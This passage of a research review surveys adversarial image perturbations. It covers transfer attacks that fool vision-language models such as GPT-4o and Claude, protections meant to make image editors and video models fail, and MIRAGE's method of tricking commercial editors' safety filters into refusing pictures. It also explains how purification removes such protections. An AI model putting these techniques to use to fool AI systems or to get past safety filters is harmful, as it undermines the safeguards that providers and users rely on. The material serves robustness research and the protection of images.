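Yu and colleagues tested this on image-text retrieval, where an attack succeeds if the correct caption no longer ranks first. Their surrogate was ALBEF, which mixes image and text features in shared layers. Raising b from 0 to 0.9 increased the success rate on a CLIP transformer from 57 to 70 per cent. At b = 1 it fell to 64 per cent, so the reference gradient also contains something useful. The correction made little difference on TCL, which has a similar design to ALBEF. Perturbations made on the meaningless image had also transferred better to related models than to unrelated ones, which suggests that related models share some of what Yu and colleagues call surrogate-specific.

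Their results on chatbots are harder to interpret. At a budget of 8/255, they report untargeted success rates of 67 per cent on GPT-4o and 68 per cent on Claude 3.5, compared with 59 and 53 per cent for an earlier attack. A trial counted as a success if the answer's CLIP similarity fell below the average for unaltered images. By that rule, about half of the unaltered images would usually count as successes too. The 10.5 per cent rate on BLIP-2 is hard to reconcile with this rule because it is far below one half. The comparison between the two attacks may still be informative, but the rates are not reliable.

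*Grounding-Driven Attack* concentrates the perturbation on particular regions of the image because a CLIP encoder and a vision-language model attend to different parts of a picture. The most important 20 per cent of patches for CLIP ViT-L/14 and for LLaVA had an overlap of 0.11 (shared area divided by combined area). Two random selections of that size would overlap about as much, even though LLaVA contains that encoder. Regions that CLIP linked to a written description of the picture had an overlap of 0.22 with LLaVA's.

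The attack therefore locates the objects named in a caption and gives those regions most of the perturbation budget. The budget of 8/255 is an average across pixels, and only a fifth of it is spread evenly. If the objects filled a quarter of the picture, pixel values there could change by about 27/255. With three CLIP surrogates and random resizing, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 67 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82 per cent on GPT-5.4, 8 to 18 points higher than the next best attack. These rates are not comparable with M-Attack's, because this attack is untargeted and the tests did not include M-Attack.

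No study has tested all these methods with the same surrogates, budget and judging rule. Zhao and colleagues come closest, and their results show how much the surrogates matter. They added DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without captions) and the encoder of InternVL3-1B (a small vision-language model) to their CLIP ensemble. This raised M-Attack-V2's success rate from 60 to 73 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 61 to 75 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains are about as large as those from averaging over crops.

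### What a judged success means

M-Attack counts an attack as successful if the tested model's description of the perturbed image resembles its description of the target picture. The threshold of 0.3 allows a loose resemblance. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions met this threshold for 60 per cent of M-Attack-V2's images but included every keyword for only 20 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 97 and 48 per cent.

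The rule is lenient, but it seldom counts unrelated answers as successes. AttackVLM barely affects the newer models, so its results can serve as a rough control. Its success rates in the same tests were 0 to 5 per cent. At least one keyword matched in 11 to 18 per cent of the models' answers to its images, which shows roughly how often a match occurs by chance.

GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the tested models. It judged only text, so the perturbations could not directly affect its judgments, but it may give higher scores to descriptions worded like its own. Sol's success rate was almost the same as Astra's, which suggests that any bias is small. A second judge from another company would be a better check.

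A judged success also doesn't show that the original content has disappeared. An answer that mentions both the target and the original subject could pass, which would be a failure for someone trying to hide an object. A judged success doesn't show that the model would follow harmful requests either, which was the aim of the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Extra reasoning offered little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 per cent of images against o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture. In some cases o3 examined the suspicious area and still gave an answer close to the target. This may be because reasoning takes place after the encoder has encoded the image incorrectly.

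### Why rates differ between model families

In 2025, Claude models seemed much more robust than GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found one reason when they tried M-Attack-V2 with pairs of surrogates that have the same patch size:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
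| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |

Claude 3.7 resisted perturbations made with small-patch encoders, but those made with large-patch encoders fooled it more often than they fooled Gemini. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from a mismatch with the usual surrogates. Claude's encoder may use large patches, or its software may shrink images before encoding them. Either would make coarse perturbations more effective. Surrogates don't have to be CLIP models, since two DINOv2 encoders, trained without captions, did almost as well on GPT-4o as the best CLIP pair.

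Zhao and colleagues used such tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to help choose their final ensemble, so these three models were not entirely unseen. The models from late 2026 are a fairer test of the ensemble, although Zhao and colleagues chose the step size partly from results on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The ranking of Claude and OpenAI's models has since reversed. M-Attack's success rate was 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On OpenAI's models, it was 95 per cent on GPT-4o, 98 per cent on GPT-5 and 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra. The judge was GPT-4o for the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones, but a stricter judge can't explain why the rate rose on Claude and fell on OpenAI's models.

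OpenAI may have switched to an encoder less closely related to CLIP. The large gains on GPT-6 from adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 to the surrogates are consistent with this. But OpenAI may also have trained the new encoder to resist perturbations, and success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

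## 2025 and 2026: image editors and video models that resist transfer

Anyone can now upload a photograph to a commercial editor and change it with a written instruction. The companies don't publish their editors' weights, so an owner's protective perturbation has to transfer from another model. In June 2026, *MIRAGE* tested three earlier protections under these conditions, and they had almost no effect.

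### Protections that failed on commercial editors

The test used 148 pictures. A hundred came from ImgEdit-Bench, a varied collection of images with editing instructions. The other 48 were photographs of people, and the instruction was always to put the person in an office. The researchers computed the protections on FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a small editor with public weights, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They kept the pictures at full size, up to 1024 × 1024 pixels, and sent them to three services. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash to judge whether each edit had failed.

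| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, whole model | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, VAE only | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |

The judging rules made it easy for a protection to count as successful. For photographs of people, an edit failed if the person no longer looked the same. For other pictures, it failed if it ignored the instruction, changed anything else, lost the subject or looked poor. The table has no row for unperturbed pictures, so even these low rates may overstate the effect. In the published examples, the same perturbations did damage edits by FLUX, the surrogate model, so the optimisation had worked but its effect didn't transfer.

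### Reported transfer between open models

BlurGuard and TDAE had both shown some transfer in earlier tests. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, start from PhotoGuard's attack on the VAE and blur the perturbation before adding it. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions with masks Mᵣ, and the protected image is

x + Σᵣ Mᵣ · G(δ; σᵣ)

where G is a Gaussian blur and σᵣ is its width in region r. The method first chooses the widths so that the protected image keeps roughly the original's balance of coarse and fine detail. It then optimises δ with the widths fixed. The main purpose is to make the perturbation survive processing, but Kim and colleagues also tested transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 2.1, at 16/255:

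| Protection | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, VAE only | 134 | 0.36 |
| SDS | 143 | 0.36 |
| Mist | 147 | 0.40 |
| AdvDM | 151 | 0.40 |
| BlurGuard | 153 | 0.41 |

Both metrics compare edits of the protected pictures with edits of the originals. BlurGuard ranks first by a small margin. It scores 19 points higher on FID than PhotoGuard, which is a more informative comparison because both methods attack the same encoder. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise with controlled frequencies generalises better across models, which would be consistent with blurred gradients improving attacks on defended classifiers. But BlurGuard also replaces the sign update with a gradient scaled to a fixed length, so blurring may not account for the whole gain.

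TDAE aims at transfer directly. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, designed it as two additions to existing protections. One of them looks for perturbations around which the surrogate's loss is flat. It computes the gradient g₁ at the current image, moves a short distance h in that direction and computes the gradient g₂ there. The update then follows the sign of

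g₁ − (λ/h) · s · (g₂ − g₁)

where s is +1 if the loss rose over that distance and −1 if it fell, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the loss rose and λ/h = 1. A pixel value with g₁ = +0.2 and g₂ = +0.25 gets +0.15 and still increases. If g₂ is +0.5, it gets −0.1 and decreases, because the slope there steepens too fast. Flat regions should transfer better because a slightly different model shifts the loss surface, and a perturbation on a narrow peak then falls off it. The attack from the Bard study looked for flat regions for the same reason.

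TDAE also accounts for the editing instruction, which the image's owner can't know in advance. At regular intervals, it keeps the image fixed and changes the vectors that represent the instruction, within a small limit, to bring the edit as close as possible to succeeding. It then updates the image to defeat that altered instruction. This resembles EOT over the wording of the prompt, except that TDAE searches for the hardest variation instead of drawing one at random.

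Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 portraits, landscapes and artworks. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, for perturbations computed on InstructPix2Pix. (SA is a protection that attacks cross-attention.)

| Protection | InstructPix2Pix | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, whole model | 0.316 | 0.466 | 0.245 |
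| PhotoGuard with TDAE | 0.380 | 0.493 | 0.275 |
| SA | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.349 |
| SA with TDAE | 0.440 | 0.489 | 0.366 |

TDAE raised every score, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 on the unseen models. Scores were higher on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than on the surrogate, InstructPix2Pix. Stable Diffusion 1.4 may change its output more whenever the input changes, so the columns are not comparable, and the higher scores probably don't mean that the protections work better there. The two models are also closely related, because InstructPix2Pix is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The distances were smallest on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture.

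### A changed edit can still be a successful edit

The difference in metrics partly explains why BlurGuard transferred in one test and failed in the other. The perturbation budget can't explain it, since both tests used 16/255. LPIPS and FID measure any difference from the edit of the unprotected picture. If the instruction is to add a lion and the editor adds a convincing lion in a different pose, the distance rises even though the edit has succeeded. The judge in *MIRAGE* would count that edit as a failure of the protection.

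In most of the tests that Tang and co-workers reported in 2025, diffusion models still edited protected pictures as prompted, and the added noise sometimes made the result follow the prompt more closely. One possible reason is that the perturbation hides some of the original content, so the editor relies more on the text. A closer match to the prompt is worse than no protection for an owner who wants the edit to fail, but it would count as a success under LPIPS. The evidence for transfer between open models is therefore weaker than it appears from the scores.

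### Encoders, resolution and extra descriptions

The commercial editors probably use different encoders from FLUX.2 Klein, work at higher resolutions than older models and use the photograph in other ways. No study of these services has separated these causes, but tests on open editors give some clues.

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, used two recent editors with public weights: FLUX.2, with 32 billion parameters, and FIBO-Edit, with 8 billion. They recomputed earlier protections for each editor, with full access to its weights. Their benchmark, VetoBench, has 300 tasks. Half of them change something within the existing scene, such as putting a hat on a cat. The other half place the person or object in a new scene. Two thirds of the tasks ask for defamatory or violent pictures, all of them based on synthetic photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the edits, and the edit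 success rates were:

| Protection | FLUX.2, budget 4/255 | FIBO-Edit, budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 58% |
| PhotoGuard, VAE only | 48% | 46% |
| EditShield | 25% | 50% |
| DeContext | 62% | 20% |
| VETO | 3% | 10% |

PhotoGuard and EditShield both displace the VAE latent. With a budget of 12/255, PhotoGuard reduced FLUX.2's success rate from 81 to 12 per cent. So an attack on the encoder can work well against a modern editor if the image's owner has the encoder that the editor uses. The commercial editors resisted the same kind of attack at 16/255, and a mismatch between encoders is the most obvious explanation.

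High resolution alone doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to protecting a picture when the surrogate is the editor itself. Grebe and colleagues also tested 40 real photographs, some as large as 1,024 pixels on a side. FLUX.2 carried out 75 per cent of the edits on the unprotected photographs and 15 per cent after PhotoGuard was applied. An unknown service may still resize or crop the picture in a way that the owner didn't allow for.

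Targeting the right encoder may not be enough to disrupt FIBO-Edit. PhotoGuard left its success rate at 32 per cent even with a budget of 32/255. Before each edit, a vision-language model generates a structured description of the photograph and the planned change for FIBO-Edit to use. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description gives the editor additional cues about the source image. If so, a perturbation would have to mislead the vision-language model as well as the VAE. Commercial editors may well have a similar component, but their developers don't publish enough detail to tell.

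### Attacking the attention to the photograph

Many older diffusion editors start from a noisy version of the photograph. FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit start the new picture, which Grebe and colleagues call the canvas, from pure noise and keep the encoded photograph as a separate set of tokens. A transformer processes the instruction, the canvas and the photograph together, and attention lets every part of the canvas draw on any part of the photograph at each layer and denoising step. The editor can therefore put a face from the photograph into a new scene.

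VETO tries to make this retrieval unselective. Let aⱼ be the attention that one canvas token gives to patch j of the photograph. The entropy −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ is low when the attention falls on one or two patches and high when it is spread evenly. The method maximises

H(canvas → photograph) + H(photograph → canvas)

where each H adds up this entropy over all tokens in one direction. The second term is there because the photograph's tokens also attend to the canvas.

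The attention weights of a token sum to 1 over the instruction, the canvas and the photograph together. If m is the share that goes to the photograph, and q describes how this share is divided among the patches, the entropy equals m · H(q) − m log m. It therefore depends on both the amount of attention and its spread. With only four patches and natural logarithms, for example:

| Attention on the photograph | Division among four patches | Entropy |
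|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97, 1, 1 and 1% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 25% each | 1.04 |
| 10% | 97, 1, 1 and 1% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 25% each | 0.37 |

VETO pushes the editor towards the second row, where the canvas takes in a lot of the photograph but only as an undifferentiated average. DeContext, an earlier protection, minimises m, which does not distinguish between the last two rows. In the third row, the canvas still takes nearly all of its information from one patch, and later layers can build on it. When Grebe and colleagues changed VETO only to minimise m, edit success rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit.

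The owner knows neither the future instruction nor the canvas that it will produce. VETO uses an empty instruction and builds a stand-in for the canvas by mixing the encoded photograph with noise η:

cₜ = (1 − t) · E(x + δ) + t · η

Each update averages the gradients from ten values of t and adds the average to a running total with a decay factor of 0.9, as in MI-FGSM. A hundred updates take about 70 seconds per picture on one data-centre GPU. The method uses both momentum and averaging over t in all of these comparisons, so their separate contributions are unknown.

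By default, VETO passes gradients to the pixels only through the stand-in canvas. In an ablation that passed them through the photograph's own tokens instead, edit success on FLUX.2 rose by 19 points, so the default evidently yields a better perturbation for this editor. This is surprising because during a real edit the canvas starts from pure noise, and the perturbation can enter only through the photograph's tokens. The reason is unclear. On FIBO-Edit, the two routes gave the same edit success.

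At a budget of 4/255, VETO reduced FLUX.2's editing success rate to 3 per cent. Human raters put the rate at 4 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for unprotected pictures. An attacker can also repeat an edit and keep the best result. When Grebe and colleagues allowed five attempts per task, at least one succeeded in 7 per cent of tasks with VETO and 52 per cent with DeContext, which used a much larger budget of 32/255.

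### Transfer within one family of editors

These results are all white-box. Grebe and colleagues optimised perturbations on a compressed copy of FLUX.2 with low-precision weights, then tested transfer by reusing those perturbations on four variants of FLUX.2.

| FLUX.2 variant | Edit success, unprotected | Edit success with VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy used for the optimisation | 81% | 3.3% |
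| Full-precision model | 77% | 6.0% |
| Turbo, distilled to need fewer steps | 77% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned for a painter's style | 67% | 1.3% |
| Klein 4B, a smaller relative | 70% | 4.3% |

The protection remained almost as effective. This matters because people who run an editor on their own computer often choose a fine-tuned or distilled version. Three of the variants are adaptations of the same model, so the perturbation is acting on nearly the same network. Image jailbreaks similarly transfer in part between near-copies of a vision-language model. Klein 4B is more interesting because it has far fewer parameters and isn't a direct descendant. It may still share FLUX.2's image encoder or much of its training, and the test doesn't show which of these the perturbation depends on.

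Klein 4B was also the surrogate when PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and TDAE failed to transfer to commercial services. Those methods have different objectives from VETO, so the two tests aren't a controlled comparison, but together they suggest that a perturbation can transfer easily within a family of editors and hardly at all outside it.

Grebe and colleagues optimised one perturbation per image against FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together. They divided each editor's gradient by its mean absolute value, so that neither dominated, and averaged the results. With 200 updates at 12/255, edit success fell to 1.7 per cent on FLUX.2 and 7.7 per cent on FIBO-Edit. The shared perturbation was no weaker on FIBO-Edit than one made for that editor alone, which reduced edit success to 10 per cent after 100 updates. An owner can therefore protect an image against several known editors at once, though this takes more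 computation. The method still requires white-box access to each editor, so it offers no way to optimise against a closed service.

### Aiming at the filter instead of the generator

*MIRAGE* targets the safety filters of commercial editors rather than the generator. These filters check uploaded pictures and reject those that break the provider's rules. The method perturbs a harmless photograph so that the filter misclassifies it as forbidden content, and the service then refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction.

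The researchers had no access to these filters, but assumed that they work on vectors like CLIP's. From the providers' terms of use they identified forbidden kinds of content, and for the main tests they chose five sexually explicit images and three text descriptions as a target set T. For each surrogate i, the similarity to the targets is

φᵢ(x + δ) = (1/|T|) · Σ_{y in T} cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(y) )

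where fᵢ encodes a picture or a text. The optimiser maximises the sum over an ensemble of CLIP-style encoders and DINOv2. ShieldGemma 2, a public moderation model, is also in the ensemble, and contributes its own score for how unsafe the picture looks. This is image and caption matching, as in the attacks on vision-language models, with a whole category of content as the target.

Large photographs cause a difficulty. An encoder with an input of 224 × 224 pixels needs a 1024 × 1024 picture shrunk so far that about 21 original pixels merge into one. A perturbation computed only on the small version is coarse, and a filter that examines the picture at another scale may not respond to it. The method therefore adds local views:

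φᵢ(shrunken picture) + (λ/k) · Σ φᵢ(crop), summed over the k best crops

At every step, it takes 16 random crops of 256 × 256 pixels from the full-size picture, each covering a sixteenth of the area. It averages the eight that already resemble the targets most, with a weight λ of 0.25. This selection lets the optimiser concentrate on the regions where it makes progress fastest, which may be enough, because one offensive region can be reason to refuse a picture.

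Each step also applies one random crop, resize, blur, JPEG compression or flip to the picture, which is EOT with a single sample. JPEG compression uses a straight-through gradient. The listed settings don't include momentum, but noise from individual transformations can cancel out over the 5,000 steps per picture. None of the published ablations removes the random transformations, so the effect of these transformations on transfer is unknown.

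The method does reuse old gradients, but for a different purpose. To save memory, each step leaves out every surrogate with a probability of 0.3 and predicts its gradient from the last two that it computed:

g̃ = g′ + (g′ − g″) · ⟨δ′ − δ″, δ − δ′⟩ / ‖δ′ − δ″‖²

Here g′ is the latest stored gradient, computed at the perturbation δ′, and g″ is the one before it, computed at δ″. If a gradient entry fell from 0.6 to 0.4 between those two points, and the perturbation has since moved half that distance further in the same direction, the prediction is 0.3. Momentum would add the old values unchanged, so this rule handles stale gradients more carefully, at least as long as the gradient changes smoothly.

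### How often the services refused

At 16/255, GPT-Image-2 refused all of the protected pictures, Gemini refused 88.5 per cent and Grok 94.0 per cent. These rates count refusals, while the rates for PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and TDAE count bad edits. All three services refused all 48 photographs of people, so the overall rates imply that Gemini refused about 83 per cent of the other, more varied pictures and Grok about 91 per cent. Perhaps a photograph of a person can be made to resemble explicit images more easily than one of a landscape or an object.

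The results don't include a refusal rate for unaltered pictures, but another attack in the same test can serve as a rough control. Square Attack, also at 16/255, adjusted the pictures by repeatedly querying OpenAI's public moderation model. GPT-Image-2 refused 4.1 per cent of these pictures, Gemini none and Grok 0.7 per cent. So the services seldom refuse a picture just because it contains visible noise. The result also shows that an attack that fools a company's public moderation model may not fool the filter inside its editor.

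The ablations used only the 48 photographs of people, so one photograph changes a rate by about 2 points. The table gives refusal rates at the two budgets:

| Version | GPT-Image-2, 8/255 | Gemini, 8/255 | Grok, 8/255 | GPT-Image-2, 16/255 | Gemini, 16/255 | Grok, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 90% | 69% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrunken picture only | 67% | 63% | 17% | 75% | 94% | 31% |
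| Four surrogates instead of eight | 77% | 58% | 52% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Violent targets instead of sexual ones | 33% | 2% | 62% | 73% | 27% | 96% |

Adding the local views to the downscaled image raised Grok's refusal rate from 17 to 75 per cent at 8/255, but Gemini's by only 6 points. Grok's filter may process images at a higher resolution or in parts. Using more surrogates also helped, although going from six to eight made little difference on Grok.

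The best evidence that the filters detect the intended content is that refusal rates depend on the target. At the same budget of 8/255, Gemini refused 2 per cent of images perturbed towards violent targets and 69 per cent of those perturbed towards sexual ones. These rates would differ little if the filter reacted only to images that look damaged. This is targeted transfer to unseen commercial systems, which PhotoGuard and its successors did not achieve.

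Transfer to a safety filter is easier than transfer to a generator, however. A filter makes one decision, so the perturbation only has to push its score over a threshold, and providers accept some false alarms because they consider it worse to let forbidden content through. If the filter let the photograph through, the generator might still encode it correctly and edit it well. *MIRAGE* therefore shows transfer to the services' safety filters but not to their generators. Some of the refusals may have come from a second filter that checks the finished edit.

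The protection also lasts only as long as the provider keeps a filter with the same weakness. Grok's refusal rate fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026, possibly because the company updated its filter. An editor running on someone's own computer may have no filter. In a few published examples, the researchers added PhotoGuard's objective, computed on the FLUX model. The services refused to edit the resulting pictures, which also disrupted local edits. This again requires the owner to know which local editor someone will use.

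A perturbation that makes an editor's filter misclassify a picture as explicit might also set off the filter of the website where the owner wants to post it. The published tests cover only image editors.

### Image-to-video models

Protections against video generators have moved in the same direction as those against editors. Dormant mostly displaced the features that several encoders extract from a photograph. Vid-Freeze, from 2025, instead attacks the attention inside an image-to-video model, aiming to make it generate a video in which the person hardly moves. The face stays recognisable, but the video can't show the person doing anything new. Because the frames look normal, FID and LPIPS would be poor measures of this effect, and a measure of movement is needed.

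Attention patterns depend on a generator's weights and layout even more than encoder features do. Vid-Freeze, like VETO, should therefore strongly affect the generator used for the optimisation and its close variants, but only weakly affect others. The lack of transfer across architectures in *IPV-Bench* is consistent with this expectation.

A perturbation aimed at safety filters might avoid the problem for commercial video services, as it did for image editors, and *MIRAGE* proposes this as future work. It would work only if the services check uploaded photographs with a filter that responds to the same kinds of targets.

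## 2022 to 2026: compression, purification and hardened encoders

A photograph rarely reaches a generator exactly as its owner posted it. Websites compress and resize uploads, and someone misusing a protected photograph can crop it or run it through a program that removes perturbations. A company with a vision-language model can also process every image it receives, or train the encoder to resist perturbations.

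### Ordinary processing, with and without EOT

The published tests of Dormant and MIRAGE don't isolate the effect of EOT, but Grebe and colleagues ran VETO with and without it on all 300 VetoBench tasks. Their EOT version averages the gradients from five views at every update: the whole picture, a random crop, and resized, rotated and JPEG-compressed copies. Another version adds BlurGuard's regional blurring.

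They report relative edit success, which is the edit success rate on protected pictures divided by the rate on unprotected pictures after the same processing. A value of 1 means that the protection had no effect. At a budget of 8/255, the results on FLUX.2 were:

| Processing before the edit | No EOT | BlurGuard | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Crop (scale 0.93) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
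| Shrinking to 83% and enlarging again | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| JPEG, quality 71 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| JPEG, then resizing | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| GrIDPure, a diffusion purifier | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Without EOT, the perturbation almost completely blocked edits of the untouched picture but had very little effect after a slight crop. JPEG compression followed by resizing roughly imitates what a social media site does to an upload, so an owner who posts the picture there could lose the protection before anyone tries to remove it.

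EOT clearly helps here, since the versions with and without it had the same budget and momentum. However, Grebe and colleagues both optimised and tested on FLUX.2, so the result shows how well the perturbations survive processing, not whether they transfer to other models. The first four kinds of processing also fall within the ranges that EOT sampled during optimisation, which favours EOT. GrIDPure falls outside those ranges, and EOT made little difference against it at this budget.

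BlurGuard did as well as EOT after resizing but much worse after cropping and rotation. Resizing mainly removes fine detail, and a blurred perturbation contains less of it. Cropping and rotation move the perturbation relative to the encoder's grid, and blurring may protect less against that movement. The BlurGuard version also ran without momentum, which may have weakened it.

The perturbation budget strongly affects how much EOT can achieve:

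| Budget | Version | No processing | JPEG, then resizing | GrIDPure | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | No EOT | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4/255 | EOT | 0.26 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| 16/255 | No EOT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 16/255 | EOT | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

(LPIPS here measures how much the protected picture differs from the original.)

At 4/255, EOT made the protection weaker on untouched pictures, probably because a small perturbation can't work well on five views at once. At 16/255, the protection survived compression and resizing, but the picture was far more distorted, so an owner has to give up image quality for protection that survives posting. This version of VETO reaches an LPIPS distance of 0.42, while Dormant's optimiser penalises anything above 0.1.

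### Why MIRAGE survives more processing

*MIRAGE* reports much better survival. On the 48 photographs of people, at 16/255, the three commercial services refused every picture before any processing. Afterwards, the refusal rates were:

| Processing before the upload | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur with a radius of 1 pixel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
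| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated photograph of a screen | 91.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Evening out the brightness levels | 93.8% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Square crop, more contrast, sharpening | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

The compression was stronger than in the test of VETO but had no measurable effect. Random transformations during optimisation may be one reason. Another is that MIRAGE optimises on a shrunken version of the picture as well as on full-resolution crops. The part of the perturbation that works on the shrunken version has to be coarse, and a 1-pixel blur or a reduction to half size hardly affects coarse patterns. The filter also makes a single yes-or-no decision, so the perturbation can weaken somewhat without changing the refusal rate.

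None of these explanations has been tested separately. But the kind of target seems to matter at least as much as EOT, because VETO with EOT did worse at the same budget, even after milder compression.

### How diffusion purification works

Purification is meant to remove perturbations, whereas compression and blurring remove them only as a side effect. Since 2022, purification has mostly relied on diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a pretrained diffusion model.

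The first step mixes noise into the perturbed image, as diffusion editors do with latents, multiplying the image by √āₜ and the noise by √(1 − āₜ). DiffPure stops at an early timestep, where āₜ is still close to 1 and the picture remains recognisable. In the second step, the model gradually removes the noise to produce a clean picture. The model was trained only on ordinary pictures. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) explains that the model therefore tends to move a noisy image towards ordinary ones, and removes the perturbation along with the noise. The purified picture then goes to the classifier or generator.

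The main setting is the amount of noise. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. *LightPure* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which 7.5 to 15 per cent of the full number of noising steps was enough, depending on the dataset. Those experiments concerned classifiers, which can still recognise an object after the picture has lost some detail.

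Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to a range from −1 to 1, so one unit equals 127.5 brightness levels. At āₜ = 0.9, for example, a perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to about 15, and the noise, with a standard deviation of about 40 levels, hides it at any single pixel.

According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), noisy versions of the perturbed and the clean image become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the distance between them is

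‖δ‖ · √( āₜ / (1 − āₜ) )

The factor after ‖δ‖ is 3 at āₜ = 0.9, 1 at āₜ = 0.5 and ⅓ at āₜ = 0.1. But ‖δ‖ combines the changes to all 786,432 pixel values in a 512 × 512 colour image. If every value changes by the full 16 levels, the distance at āₜ = 0.9 is more than 300 standard deviations. Someone who knew both the photograph and the exact perturbation could easily detect it by adding up tiny matching differences over the whole image.

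So the denoiser has to remove the perturbation, because the noise alone doesn't erase it. The denoiser can do this because it has no information about the pattern and treats irregular detail as noise. This suggests that a perturbation resembling ordinary picture content should survive better. M-Attack's perturbations, which contain recognisable details of the target, may be an example, but this is conjecture.

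### Purifying artists' pictures

The best-known test of purification against protective perturbations is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The researchers simulated a forger who downloads an artist's pictures and trains Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them to imitate the artist's style. They assumed that the artist had protected every picture available online, and they tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at their strongest settings.

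Even without purification, Glaze was weaker than its developers had reported. Hönig and colleagues used a standard training script, which differed from the developers' script in the software library, the model and some settings. These differences were enough to weaken the protection considerably. A perturbation against style imitation therefore has to transfer to an unknown training procedure as well as to an unknown model.

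They then tried four countermeasures:

- adding a small amount of random noise to the pictures before training;
- DiffPure, with the newer Stable Diffusion XL as the purifier;
- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a diffusion model;
- IMPRESS++, a more elaborate method that requires access to the model's weights.

Noisy Upscaling adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with Stable Diffusion's upscaler. It is a small change to a countermeasure that Glaze was supposed to withstand, in which the Glaze developers compressed pictures with JPEG before upscaling them. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnified the blocky traces of compression instead of removing them. The upscaler was trained on pictures with added random noise, so it is good at removing such noise. Replacing the compression with random noise gave clean pictures and removed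 much of Glaze's protection.

Hönig and colleagues judged the results with a user study, because automatic measures such as CLIP similarity are unreliable for style. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, trained models on 18 pictures by each artist and generated images for ten prompts. Paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared an image from a model trained on protected pictures, with or without a countermeasure, with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. In separate questions, they chose which image looked better and which captured the artist's style better. If a countermeasure worked perfectly, participants would choose each image about half the time.

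Hönig and colleagues conclude that a forger can easily bypass all three protections and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected art. Questions about quality and about style gave very similar results. These human judgments are stronger evidence than a change in FID because they directly measure whether people accept the imitation.

The participants were not artists, who might notice differences that the participants missed. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that the participants represent potential buyers, so an imitation that convinces them can already harm the artist's business.

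### Dormant after purification

Zhou and colleagues tested six purifiers on photographs protected with Dormant. The table also lists the share of the damage that remained after purification. For example, protection raised FVD from 363 to 1,364. After DiffPure, FVD was still 128 points above the unprotected value, or 13 per cent of the rise.

| Purifier | FVD | Rise remaining | FID | Rise remaining |
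|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,364 | 100% | 245 | 100% |
| Impress | 1,386 | 102% | 259 | 108% |
| DDSPure | 762 | 40% | 127 | 34% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 673 | 31% | 144 | 44% |
| Diffshortcut | 606 | 24% | 153 | 49% |
| DiffPure | 491 | 13% | 94 | 16% |
| GrIDPure | 466 | 10% | 101 | 20% |
| Unprotected photographs | 363 | 0% | 65 | 0% |

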